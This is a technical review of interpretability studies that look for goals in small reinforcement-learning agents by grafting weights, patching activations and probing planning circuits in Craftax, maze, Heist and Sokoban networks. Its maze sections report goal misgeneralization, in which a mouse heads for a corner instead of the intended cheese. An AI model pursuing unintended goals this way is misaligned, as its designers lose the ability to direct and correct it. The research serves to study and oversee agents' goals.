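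The agent was a transformer with about 5 million parameters that received recent observations as input. Bush trained it for 1 billion steps on the ordinary game, which rewards a player for completing a series of achievements.

He first looked for the goal in the agent's activations by training linear probes on them to predict which achievement the agent would complete next, which item it would gather or craft, and which square it would interact with. The probes were accurate, but so were probes trained only on the raw observation. Someone who knows what an agent can see and what it is carrying can often guess its next move, so a successful prediction is little evidence that the agent represents a goal. Adding the probes' directions to the activations also failed to make the agent pursue other goals.

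Bush then turned to the weights. He fine-tuned copies of the agent for 50 million steps on each of twelve new rewards:

- killing cows, snails, zombies or skeletons
- making torches or arrows
- gathering coal, iron, stone or wood
- placing stone on water or lava

During fine-tuning he heavily penalised absolute changes in the weights, which amounts to maximising

*J*(θ′, *R*′) − *λ* Σᵢ |θ′ᵢ − θᵢ|,

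where *J*(θ′, *R*′) is again the average return under the new reward and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty, which takes the place of the ideal search's count of changed weights. Each unit of movement costs *λ*, however far the weight has already moved. A weight that is still at its original value therefore has a reason to move only if doing so raises the return by more than *λ* per unit of movement, and most weights should barely move. A penalty on squared changes would have a different effect, because very small changes would cost almost nothing and training would spread the change across many weights.

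After fine-tuning, Bush ranked the weights by how much they had changed, grafted the top ones into the original agent, and measured its return over 1,000 episodes under the new reward. Grafting between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the network, was enough for the original agent to match the fine-tuned one. Panigrahi and colleagues had found that the most-changed weights worked poorly when only a few were grafted, so the penalty may explain why this ranking worked for Bush.

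Fine-tuning on each new reward took 5% as many steps as the original training, so all twelve took 60%. Bush repeated the fine-tuning with five random seeds per reward to see whether the same weights would change. These runs took 3 billion steps, three times the original training. That is practical for a small agent, but a researcher who wanted to map many goals in a model that takes much more compute to train would need a more efficient method.

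Bush reports that the most-changed weights overlapped significantly across the five seeds. Chance cannot explain this, because two random sets of 25,000 weights from a network of 5 million would share only about 125, and five such sets would almost never all share even one. Sets for different rewards also overlapped in ways that made intuitive sense. For example, the sets for hunting zombies and hunting skeletons, which require similar skills, had a lot in common.

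He also grafted the weights for two goals at once, averaging the values of any weight that appeared in both sets. The agent then mostly pursued both goals.

Bush considers it plausible that the grafted weights evaluate how attractive actions are for particular goals. But he thinks the agent probably relies on reflexes tied to specific goals, which respond directly to what it sees, rather than planning ahead. Fine-tuning on coal might only strengthen the reflexes that already lead it to mine coal. He found no common set of goal weights that he could redirect to any target, and concludes that the method can promote goals the agent acquired in training but may not be able to install arbitrary ones. He suggests that this limit may matter less for agents built on language models, which may have learned goals about almost anything from their training text.

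### How well Bush checked the grafts

Bush reported enough to answer only part of the four checks derived from the ideal search.

| Check | What Bush reported | What he did not report |
|---|---|---|
| The goal changes | Return on the new reward | Return on the original reward |
| Capability survives | Same return as the fine-tuned agent | Comparison with a specialist trained on the new reward alone |
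| Other sets of the same size fail | Nothing directly | Random sets, grafted or retrained |
| The same set works for novel goals | Overlap between the sets for different goals | Retraining one goal's set on another goal |

The return on the original reward is important here because ten of Bush's twelve new rewards are for things the ordinary game already rewards the first time a player does them in an episode. An agent that still pursued all its old goals and killed a few more cows would do better on the cow reward. The grafts for two goals also suggest that a graft adds to what the agent pursues and doesn't necessarily replace it.

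Capability is the best-supported check, but matching the fine-tuned agent would be easy if the penalty had kept that agent from learning the task well. A specialist trained from scratch would be a harder standard to meet.

Grafting the same number of randomly chosen weights would have been a weak control, because the penalty keeps most weights close to their original values and copying them would change almost nothing. A fair control would fine-tune only the randomly chosen weights on the new reward, as in the truthfulness experiment.

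The novel-goal test would be easy to add. A researcher could take the 50,000 weights that changed most in retraining on cows, freeze the rest, and train the agent to gather iron. If the agent learned this as well with those weights as with the ones that changed most for iron, that would suggest a shared goal mechanism, which Bush did not find. The agent should also do worse with random sets of the same size. Otherwise, the result would show only that 50,000 weights are enough to learn the task.

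Even if the missing checks gave good results, a successful graft of 500 weights would prove only that the smallest sufficient set contains at most 500 weights.

### Why fine-tuning changes so few weights

Recent studies of language models have found that reinforcement learning often leaves most of a network's weights unchanged, even with no penalty for changing them. This makes the Craftax results less striking.

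*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning. Only about 5% to 30% of the weights had changed, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on example answers changed at least 85%. The changed weights were scattered through nearly every matrix. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the training and let only those weights change, they got nearly the same model as before.

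The choice of weights was also fairly consistent. Two runs that differed only in their random seed had 60.5% of their changed weights in common, compared with the 36.7% expected by chance. Mukherjee and colleagues think the changes are sparse mainly because reinforcement learning usually trains a model on text similar to what it would already write, so little has to change.

*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attributes some of the sparsity to rounding. Language models usually store their weights in bfloat16, a format with only two or three significant digits. Near 1, neighbouring numbers in this format are about 0.008 apart, so adding 0.003 to a stored weight of 1 leaves it unchanged. Near 0.01 the gap is only about 0.00006, so the same increase would change the stored value. Using a measure designed for this format, Zhu and colleagues found that between 36% and 92% of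 weights stayed the same after reinforcement learning. When they used larger training steps, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared.

The visible changes still occurred in consistent places. Zhu and colleagues compared five models trained from the same starting point with different data and algorithms. In one layer, about 58% of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with about 43% expected by chance. They argue that the structure of the pretrained model influences which weights change. To test this, they rearranged the individual weights in some layers without changing what the network computed. After retraining, the overlap with a run from the unaltered model fell to chance in those layers and stayed high in the others.

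This could also explain the overlap between Bush's seeds. All his fine-tuning runs started from the same agent, and some of its weights may move more easily than others whatever the reward. A set can be tied to a particular goal only if it overlaps more across seeds than with the sets for unrelated goals. The resemblance between the zombie and skeleton sets suggests that the reward affects which weights move, but those two goals also require the same fighting skills.

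It is also a problem for Jose's plan to average over many rewards, because averaging would not remove a preference for certain weights if every run shares that preference. Another recent result suggests that the averaged change could also be very small. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of models that started from the same weights and separately learned mathematics by reinforcement learning. Within almost every layer, the two changes were nearly at right angles. This can happen even when two runs change many of the same weights, because they can push those weights in unrelated directions. The average of ten such changes of equal size would be about a third as large as each one (1/√10), and no direction would stand out.

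Wu and colleagues also tried to combine two mathematics models trained by reinforcement learning. Every standard merging method they tried produced a model that performed worse than the average of the two. This seems to conflict with Bush's success in combining two goals, but his grafts involved far fewer weights, which may have conflicted less often. His agent was also far smaller, and the penalty had discouraged any change whose benefit didn't outweigh it.

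### Stored there, or just easy to change there?

A small graft shows that changing certain weights can redirect a network, but it doesn't show that the original network stored its goal in those weights. The same limit applies to editing facts. Recent experiments on fine-tuning give further reasons to doubt that the goal was stored there.

Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026, *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*) fine-tuned language models by reinforcement learning while allowing only a random 1% of the weights to change. They tried 20 random sets of weights on models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and nearly all the sets matched or exceeded full fine-tuning on mathematics problems or a sorting task. Any two sets shared almost no weights, so the relevant ability was evidently not confined to one particular 1% of them. Together with the results from Mukherjee and colleagues, this means that full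 fine-tuning can favour the same weights on every run even though training almost any other set would have worked.

The number of weights mattered more than their location. Performance held up with as few as 0.05% of the weights but fell sharply at around 0.01%, which is about 49,000 weights in the smaller model. Training with random sets also needed much larger steps and collapsed more often. Bush's smallest grafts, with 500 weights, are well below that threshold, so location could matter more for them. But his network is about a hundred times smaller, so the thresholds may not be comparable.

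An even smaller change can work if it is well directed. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, froze a language model with about 7.6 billion parameters and trained just 13 new numbers, which altered many of its weight matrices at once. For each matrix *W*, the update is

*W*′ = *W* + *U*Σ(*v*₁*P*₁ + … + *v*ᵤ*P*ᵤ)*V*ᵀ,

where *U*, Σ and *V* describe the directions along which *W* acts most strongly, the *P* matrices are random and fixed, and only the numbers *v* are trained. Different matrices can share the same *v*. By training 13 such numbers, Morris and colleagues raised the model's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems from 76% to 91%, and with 120 numbers it reached 95%. (In another table, they quote a score of 88.2% for the untrained model from earlier work, so some of the gain may depend on how the test was set up.)

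The model could presumably already reason before training, and the 13 numbers that training added made it use that ability more reliably. Bush interprets his grafts similarly, though they involve coal-gathering reflexes rather than mathematics. As with rank-one edits, counting changed weights would be misleading here, because a 26-byte update can alter every entry in the matrices it touches.

Panigrahi and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a model can learn a skill in weights that would not normally hold it. When they trained only a model's biases, it learned their tasks about as well as when they trained all its parameters. But when they fine-tuned the whole model and grafted only the biases, the skill did not transfer, because ordinary fine-tuning had put it in other parameters. Grafting therefore has an advantage over training a chosen set of parameters, because it shows where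 a particular training run made the change that matters.

But that change can be in different parameters from the ones that encode the original goal, which the thermostat's designer wrote into its two biases. The table compares the sizes of the single-parameter changes that raise the target to 22 degrees.

| Parameter | Original value | New value | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bias | 20 | 24 | 4 |
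| Second bias | −20 | −22 | 2 |
| First weight | −1 | −0.82 | 0.18 |
| Second weight | 1 | 0.91 | 0.09 |

A penalty on absolute changes favours the second weight, because the network multiplies it by a temperature of about 20 degrees, so a tiny change has a large effect. Grafting that single weight produces a thermostat that regulates to 22 degrees perfectly. A researcher using this method would conclude that the goal is in one parameter, and would miss both of the numbers that the designer used.

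Fine-tuning random sets of 50,000 weights on one of Bush's rewards could test his agent for the same problem. If training most of these sets taught the agent to hunt cows as well as the grafted agent did, the location of the grafts would tell us little about where the goal is encoded. If it didn't, the location would be better evidence, but only of where the new goal was stored, not the original one. At 50 million steps each, training twenty random sets would take as many steps as training the original agent.

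## The goal signal in a maze-solving network

Mini and colleagues took a trained network that steers a mouse through mazes and looked for its goal without retraining it. They found activations about halfway through the network that track the location of the mouse's target. By changing one of these activations, they could often send the mouse to a different square.

### A mouse trained on cheese near the corner

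The network comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), which studied agents that stay competent in a new situation but pursue a goal their designers did not intend. The network controls a mouse that starts in the bottom-left corner of a maze of up to 25 by 25 squares. The mazes have no loops, so only one direct route joins any two squares. The network receives the whole maze as a 64 by 64 pixel image, has no memory, and at each step chooses one of four directions or stays put. Reaching the cheese earns 10 points and ends the episode.

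The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the picture. Training took 200 million steps on 100,000 mazes. Langosco and colleagues trained 15 versions. They put the cheese in a random free square within a region at the top right, and varied the size of that region between versions. When the region was a single square, the mouse learned to run to the corner and ignored cheese anywhere else.

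Mini and colleagues mostly studied the version with a 5 by 5 region, which is more puzzling. Running to the corner is not enough to earn the reward in this version, because the cheese may be a few squares away. Yet when the cheese is outside that region, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right. In a few mazes it reaches neither.

### Predicting the route

The researchers first investigated what the mouse's choice depends on. In many mazes, the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at what they call a decision square. They collected 5,239 runs in such mazes and used logistic regression, which estimates a probability from a weighted sum of features, to predict whether the mouse would reach the cheese. With three features, the regression was 82.4% accurate, compared with 71.4% for always predicting that the mouse would reach the cheese.

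The most useful feature was the straight-line distance between the cheese and the top-right corner. Without it, accuracy fell to 75.9%. The other two features were the distance from the decision square to the cheese, measured in steps and in a straight line. Dropping either one lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point. The mouse was less likely to go for the cheese as any of the three distances increased.

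A mouse that planned its route would care only about the number of steps to the cheese, so Mini and colleagues infer from the effect of straight-line distance from the decision square that cheese-seeking is partly set off by seeing cheese nearby. But this effect is the least secure of the three. The two distances from the decision square tend to rise together, which makes their effects hard to separate. In a discussion of the results, Mini and colleagues also noted that straight-line distance did not help in some regressions on a second set of mazes. Across thirteen networks trained with different cheese regions, its coefficient was zero in three and had the opposite sign in one.

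The regression shows that the mouse's choice between cheese and corner depends on the maze. A search for this network's goal therefore has at least two targets, as well as whatever determines the choice between them.

### Eleven channels that track the cheese

A convolutional layer's output consists of channels, each of which is a grid of activations laid out like the picture. At the point the researchers examined, the network has 128 channels of 16 by 16, or 32,768 activations in all. They moved the cheese around a maze and found eleven channels in which a patch of positive values moved with it. The clearest was channel 55, which normally has a value of around 0.6 at the cheese and negative values elsewhere.

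An activation pattern that tracks the cheese may not affect the mouse's behavior, so the researchers next used activation patching, copying the eleven channels' activations from one maze into a run on another. If the channels matter only because they carry the cheese's location, the swap should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, and when it is in a different place, the mouse should behave as though the cheese had moved.

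Across 200 mazes, swapping in activations from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the most likely move at the decision square 40% of the time. Swapping in activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place changed it 11% of the time. A second test measured the change in the probabilities of all moves, averaged over every open square of 30 mazes. It included a control that swapped eleven other channels chosen at random.

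| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese-tracking channels had a larger effect when the cheese's location differed. But about 70% of that effect remained when the location was the same, so these channels must also carry something else that influences the mouse. These numbers are weaker than Mini and colleagues would expect if the channels carried only the cheese's location, and they suspect they picked channels with an unusually strong influence on behaviour. The average also includes many squares where the cheese's location makes little difference to the right move. This dilutes the effect, so the test at decision squares is more informative.

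### Moving the target by hand

If the rest of the network uses channel 55 to locate the cheese, writing a false location into the channel should redirect the mouse. The researchers set one activation in the channel to +5.5, about nine times its usual value at the cheese, and then ran the remaining layers. In many mazes, the mouse went to the part of the maze that corresponded to the edited activation instead of to the real cheese.

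The effect is measured by the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct move along the route to a target square. If a route has four moves with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the score is (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3)^(1/4), or about 0.68. Scores can be compared between routes of different lengths, but they are not success rates. A mouse that made each correct move with a probability of 0.68 would follow a 20-step route without a mistake less than once in a thousand attempts.

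With the cheese removed, editing channel 55 gave an average score of 0.647 over all the open squares of 13-by-13 mazes. Setting one activation in each of the eleven channels to +1.0 worked better, with an average of 0.695, even though each edit was much smaller.

Success also depended on where the target was. The mouse's habitual route runs from the bottom left to the top right. With an edit to the seven most effective channels, the score was about 0.9 for targets on that route, below 0.3 for targets 25 steps off it, and about 0.2 for the most distant ones. The unedited mouse is also less likely to visit squares far from the route, and the edit improved the score at every distance. But when the target was far from the route, the mouse often still went to the top right. When asked about the largest mazes, one researcher from Mini et al. guessed that edits to about eleven activations would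 succeed half the time for the top-left corner and 14% of the time for the bottom right.

Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms that they did not find. This is likely, since eleven channels in a single layer already carry much the same information. But the comparison does not prove it, because one very large number is a crude imitation of the pattern that real cheese produces. A better test would copy the eleven channels' activations from a maze with cheese on the target square into a maze with no cheese. Any remaining gap would have to come from the other 117 channels.

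Other interventions also point to redundancy. Setting all of channel 55 to zero made the mouse only slightly less inclined to seek cheese. A broader edit had a much larger effect. The researchers recorded the layer's activations for a maze with and without cheese, then subtracted the difference whenever the network ran on that maze with cheese. Across 100 mazes, the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square fell from 0.81 to 0.03.

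### Where the cheese is and whether to seek it

Most of the evidence suggests that these edits changed where the network detects the cheese rather than the mouse's goal. Subtracting the difference between the two sets of activations often had the same effect on the mouse as hiding the cheese. Adding the difference did almost nothing, though it should have strengthened any general desire for cheese. The difference also worked in another maze only if the cheese there was within about two squares of its position in the first maze.

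A simplified calculation shows how a target's location differs from a preference. Suppose that the network gave each destination a score of

*w* × (cheese signal) + *u* × (corner signal),

where the signals are activations and *w* and *u* are parameters. Let *w* be 3 and *u* be 1, with a cheese signal of 0.6 at the cheese and a corner signal of 1 at the corner.

| Change | Score of the cheese's square | Score of the corner | Score of an empty square |
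|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Cheese signal at the empty square set to 5.5 | 1.8 | 1 | 16.5 |
| *w* lowered from 3 to 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |

The second row shows the kind of edit Mini and colleagues made. Editing the signal this way is like turning the dial on the adjustable thermostat. The mouse goes to the empty square, but it is still following the cheese signal, and the edit has to be repeated with a new location for each new target. The edit in the third row changes the preference, so with *w* at 0.5, the mouse prefers the corner in every maze like this one, wherever the cheese is.

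The edit to channel 55 doesn't correspond to any possible change in that layer's existing parameters. A convolutional layer applies the same filters at every position and has one bias per channel, so no single weight or bias could raise the activation at just one square.

A reader objected that channel 55 might simply encode a belief about where the cheese is. One of the researchers replied that changing that belief is part of redirecting the motivation, which must ultimately consist of simple computations. Mini and colleagues pointed out that different cheese-tracking channels seem to start computations that make the mouse more likely to pursue cheese under slightly different conditions. If so, the parameters applied to these channels would contain several conditional preferences for cheese. The reader also objected that once an agent makes complicated plans, there may be no reliable way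 to predict what it will do when someone edits its beliefs.

The 2022 definition is about parameters, and these experiments did not change any. The study found the signal that gives one of the network's goals its current target. The preference for cheese must lie in the parameters that produce this signal and in those that use it, but the study did not isolate either group.

### From the signal to the weights

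The eleven channels do narrow the search. A three-by-three filter, the usual size in this design, has 3 × 3 × 128 = 1,152 weights if it reads 128 channels. The last convolution before the examined point has one such filter for each channel it writes to, so about 12,700 of its weights write to the eleven channels. The next convolution uses a similar number to read them. Together these are about 25,000 weights, or 0.7% of the network, though earlier layers also contribute to the channels and later ones also read them.

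The weights that write the signal probably determine what counts as cheese. If somebody adjusted them to respond to a red gem, the mouse might seek gems in every maze, like the retargeted maze planner. The weights that read the signal probably determine how strongly the cheese attracts the mouse compared with the corner. Either group could contain goal-encoding parameters, depending on whether the new goal is a different object or a different balance between the two existing goals.

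*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* examines the last convolutional layer of the same network. Many channels in this layer indicate a direction, and the activations of channel 121 have a high sum when the mouse should go up. In mazes like those used in training, following that channel leads to the cheese. When the cheese is elsewhere, the channel often indicates the way to the corner, and the mouse still goes up about 95% of the time when the sum is high.

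In another experiment from that post, setting channel 121 to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner raised the share in which the mouse found the cheese from 40% to 52%. The channel therefore helps to cause the unintended behaviour. It already favours the corner in many mazes, which suggests that part of the choice between the two goals happens before the last convolutional layer. Information was widely spread in this layer as well. In one maze, zeroing sixteen important channels changed the policy considerably, but the mouse would still have gone to the cheese.

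Tracing a signal back to weights is difficult partly because of the nonlinear function in each layer. Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024), in *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, avoided the problem by redesigning the network. An ordinary filter *u* computes ReLU(*u*·*x*) on a patch *x* of its input. Theirs multiplies the outputs of two filters, (*u*·*x*)(*v*·*x*), which can always be rewritten as a weighted sum of squares,

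Σᵢ *λ*ᵢ (*f*ᵢ·*x*)².

We can compute the patterns *f*ᵢ, called eigenfilters, and their strengths *λ*ᵢ directly from the weights, without running the network. For example, if *u* is (1, 1) and *v* is (1, −1), the output is (*x*₁ + *x*₂)(*x*₁ − *x*₂) = *x*₁² − *x*₂². The first input raises the unit's output and the second lowers it.

Their redesigned agents performed about as well as ordinary ones on four games, including a maze game with cheese. To find the weights that detect cheese, they trained a probe on 2,000 mazes with cheese at one position and 2,000 with no cheese. They split the probe into combinations of channels and computed which eigenfilters in the preceding layer write to the most important combination. One of the two eigenfilters that stood out responded most strongly at the cheese but also responded to other things. The second reduced those other responses without cancelling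 the response to cheese.

This provides the step from activations to parameters that the original study lacks, but only for the weights that write the signal. The most important combination of channels accounted for just 30% of the variance in the probe's weights, and reaching 90% took sixteen combinations. Oozeer and colleagues call their results preliminary. Their main ablations measured how many eigenfilters the mouse needs to solve mazes, so they don't show that editing the cheese detectors would give it a new goal. The method also requires training a new agent, so it cannot be applied to the network that Mini and colleagues studied.

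### What the search costs

Looking for the signal takes little computation. The most computationally demanding part was measuring how well the mouse could be drawn to every square. A 25-by-25 maze has 337 open squares, so testing each one as a target from every position takes 337², or about 114,000, forward passes. Testing 100 mazes with four kinds of intervention would take at most 45 million passes, less than a quarter of the number of steps in the original training. The true figure would be much lower, because most mazes are smaller and only the squares on the route to each target need a forward pass.

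Human inspection is harder to scale. At one minute per channel, a person would need about two hours to inspect a layer of 128 channels and 32 hours to inspect fifteen such layers, which is still manageable for a small network. But inspection worked here because each channel is a map of the picture, so a person could see its activity move with the cheese. A person couldn't look for a goal such as giving honest answers this way, because it has no location in the input.

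Extending the search to parameters would also take little compute at first. Setting each of the 25,000 candidate weights to zero in turn and checking the mouse's move at 200 decision squares would take 5 million forward passes. But removing one weight at a time would probably have little effect, because so many channels carry similar information. Retraining only these weights to make the mouse seek gems, and comparing the result with retraining equally many other weights from the same layers, would be more decisive. Each set of weights would need its own training run.

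### Several targets in one maze

A later study examined how an agent chooses among several targets. In the game Heist, the agent collects blue, green and red keys, each of which opens a lock, and then reaches a gem. The researcher trained a smaller network with five convolutional layers for about 800 million steps, then tested it in a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one of the four objects in each arm. The agent could have gone straight to the gem, but it took the blue key first 93% of the time.

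In this network, the same channels responded to all four objects at different levels of activation, rather than each key having its own channels as cheese did in the mouse's network. Adding a constant to every activation in a layer was enough to change the agent's choice.

| Layer | Constant added | Result in the cross-shaped maze |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth group of layers | 0 | Blue key first in 93% of runs |
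| Fourth group of layers | +4.8 | Green key first in 94% |
| Fourth group of layers | −5.8 | Red key first in 52% |
| Second group of layers | +0.3 | Red key first in 75% |

The agent could still navigate, though it more often collected nothing at extreme values. There was no way to know in advance which constant would select which object. Even so, this method gave more control than Bush got by editing the Craftax agent's activations in *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*.

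The researcher proposes that strongly negative activations mark the places the agent still has to visit. As the agent collects each object, the activations around it rise towards zero. Adding a positive constant would therefore imitate a later stage of the game, when the blue key is already gone. When the researcher set the activations in three arms to zero, the agent always went to the fourth, which supports this explanation. The agent avoided the zeroed arms whatever they contained when the researcher shuffled the objects. So this edit, like the one to channel 55, affects which places the agent goes to, but does not explain why it prefers blue keys to green ones.

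The study did not trace the preference to any weights, but adding the same constant to every output of a convolutional layer is the same as adding it to the layer's biases, one per channel. Changing a few dozen parameters can therefore switch the agent from blue keys to green ones in this maze. This comes closer to the 2022 definition than anything in the cheese experiments, but it falls short as a test because the agent had already learned to fetch green keys as its second task. The researcher also reports no comparison with an agent trained to fetch green keys first, or with random changes of the same size to the same biases.

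## The planning circuit in a Sokoban-playing network

The maze studies found activations that steer an agent but traced few of them back to parameters. Researchers have gone much further with a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, explaining the way many of its weights work together to produce a plan. The network is therefore a good test of whether understanding a network in detail also reveals its goal.

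In Sokoban, a character pushes boxes around a small warehouse until every box stands on a marked target square. The character can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there and may make the level unsolvable. The levels in these studies have four boxes, four targets and a playable area of 8 by 8 squares. The agent earns 1 point for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for finishing the level. It loses 1 point for pushing a box off a target and 0.1 for every step.

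### A network that learned to plan

Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the network's design in 2019. The network has no game simulator or search procedure, so any planning it does must come from training. It has three convolutional layers, each with 32 channels laid out like the level. The layers are recurrent, meaning they keep activations from one step to the next, and the network runs through all three layers three times before each move. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained a version with 1,285,125 parameters for 2 billion steps on 900,000 levels (*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, 2024).

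Researchers can give this network extra time by showing it the opening position repeatedly and ignoring the moves it chooses. They call each repetition a thinking step. *Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports how often the network solves levels it did not train on.

| Network | Hard levels | Medium levels | Unfiltered levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, no thinking steps | 42.8% | 76.6% | 99.3% |
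| Recurrent, six thinking steps | 49.7% | 81.3% | 99.7% |
| Non-recurrent, 3.1 million parameters | 26.2% | 59.4% | 97.9% |

Thinking steps seem to help mainly by preventing early mistakes. On levels that the network solves only with extra time, it puts the first box on a target about four steps too soon when it doesn't have that time. This can block the other boxes.

*Pacing Outside the Box* (2024) describes the agent walking back and forth at the start of a level, as if to gain thinking time before its first push. Giving the agent six thinking steps removed about 75% of this early pacing. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced each loop with the same number of thinking steps, the agent then followed its original path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. Each step of pacing reduces the agent's score by 0.1 points, so an observer who judged its goal only from its movements could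 easily misread this behaviour.

### Plans in the activations

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans in an agent of the same design, trained for 250 million steps. They trained one probe to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next enter it, and another to predict the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Both probes could also predict "never". Each probe read only the 32 activations that a layer stores for that square. These probes were much more accurate than probes trained on the raw observation, whereas in Craftax the two kinds did about equally well.

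The predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn on the board. Bush and colleagues then made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra passes through its layers, and the predictions became more accurate over those passes. In the examples they inspected, routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, often several at once. Sometimes the agent dropped a short route that turned out to be blocked and formed a longer one.

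To test whether these plans control behaviour, Bush and colleagues built 25 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long route, and 25 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. They rotated and reflected the levels to expand each set to 200. Without intervention, the agent chose the short route. To steer it onto the long route, they added the probe's vector for "never" along the short route and its vector for the desired direction at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

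| Edit | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe vectors | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe vectors | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The results for random vectors varied widely from set to set, so the control is noisy, but the probe vectors did better in every comparison.

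Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder version of this test on standard levels. Editing the activations to change a box's direction worked in 49.3% of cases. The figure rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted the case as a success if any one of them worked without obviously trapping the box. Once they stopped editing, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it. The edits had therefore changed the network's route to the targets without changing its goal of getting boxes onto them.

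They also trained a probe to predict which target would receive the next box, which is closer to the content of a goal. Its predictions were mediocre, and editing the activations along the probe's direction had the intended effect in only 4.6% of cases, or 13.2% in the most favourable version of the test.

### How the weights build a plan

For the 2025 study, Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels of the 2024 network by hand.

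| What the channels represent | Number |
|---|---|
| Future box movements, by direction | 20 |
| Future agent movements, by direction | 10 |
| Several directions combined | 29 |
| The next move | 8 |
| Locations, mostly of targets | 8 |
| Unknown | 21 |

They call the first three groups path channels. In a channel for pushing boxes right, a strong activation at a square means the agent plans to push a box right from there. A route is a chain of such squares, which may span several channels. Some channels hold moves due within about 10 steps, and others hold moves 10 to 50 steps away. This lets the network plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions at different times.

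The kernels, or filters, that process the input image start a plan by activating a few squares leading away from each box and a few leading into each target. Other kernels then extend these fragments one square at a time, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. A third set makes the route turn by passing activation from one direction's channel to another's. The turning kernels have smaller weights than the extending kernels, so a route normally continues straight until negative contributions at a wall, box or target stop it.

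The same kernels also let the network abandon a bad route. When a route runs into a wall, the activation there becomes negative, and the extension kernels spread the negative value back along the route. As the route weakens, an alternative can replace it.

If a box has two open routes, the channels for different directions compete. Each strengthens itself and suppresses the others at the same square. In a simplified version, suppose "down" starts at 0.6 and "right" at 0.5, and each update adds half of a direction's own value and subtracts half of its rival's. The values become 0.65 and 0.45, then 0.75 and 0.35, then 0.95 and 0.15. A small initial advantage is enough to settle the choice within a few updates.

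Taufeeque and colleagues tested several parts of this account by intervening on the network.

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Erase the memory in all 59 path channels | Solve rate falls by 57.6% |
| Erase it in 37 random path channels | Solve rate falls by 41.3% |
| Erase it in the 37 other channels | Solve rate falls by 10.5% |
| Force a different move through the next-move channels | Works in 98.9% to 99.7% of cases |
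| Force one through the box-movement channels | Works in 86.3% |
| Force one through the agent-movement channels | Works in 53.2% |
| Make negative values at obstacles positive, in long-term channels | Keeps the route active in 85.1% |
| The same, in short-term channels | Keeps the route active in 48.9% |

Taufeeque and colleagues erased a channel's memory by replacing its activations with those that the network computes from the previous observation alone. For equal numbers of channels, this did about four times as much damage in path channels as in the others. The agent-movement channels matter only when the agent is not pushing a box, so they scored lower than the box-movement channels in a test that included both situations. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that negative values in the short-term channels often come from competition between routes as well as from dead ends.

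There is less evidence for the competition itself. In one specially built level, setting the kernels between "down" and "right" to zero left both routes active. Four more networks trained from different random starting points developed similar extension kernels, and most of the networks also showed the pattern of mutual suppression.

Editing the weights provides another test. With a small substitute for its final layers, the network can play on larger boards, but it fails on winding levels bigger than 15 by 15 because activation fades along the route. Suppose each square passes on 80% of its activation to the next, so that only 11% is left after ten squares. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 raises the share passed on to 96%, which leaves 66% after ten squares. Multiplying them by 1.4 raises it to 112%, so the activation grows without limit. The real network behaved broadly like this. When Taufeeque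 and colleagues multiplied its recurrent kernels by 1.2, it solved winding levels of up to 25 by 25, but a factor of 1.4 could trap it in a loop with chaotic activations. This edit was the opposite of retargeting because it increased the network's capability and left its goal alone.

### Looking for the goal in the circuit

The researchers had also hoped to find the network's evaluations of its plans. In a December 2023 talk, *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, Garriga-Alonso (2023) predicted that the network would hold candidate plans together with evaluations of how well each served the objective, and that probes could detect those evaluations. He had already found it very easy to see how some toy models with built-in rewards planned, but had come to think the models were unrealistic.

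In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues found no separate value attached to each plan. They could predict the network's overall estimate of future reward almost perfectly from its activations, but probably only because the activations indicate how many squares the agent will step on. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search by generating several plans and choosing the one with the highest predicted value.

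*Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a set of slides, reports that the weight-level analysis made it possible to identify the plans, a transition model and "sort of a value function". A transition model describes what each action leads to, and the extension kernels fit this description fairly well because they encode which square a push leads to. A value function rates a position or plan by the reward it should bring. The network has only "sort of" a value function because the activations that represent a route also serve as its rating. A route with strong activations survives and one with weak activations disappears, but the strength is spread over individual squares, so no single number rates the whole plan.

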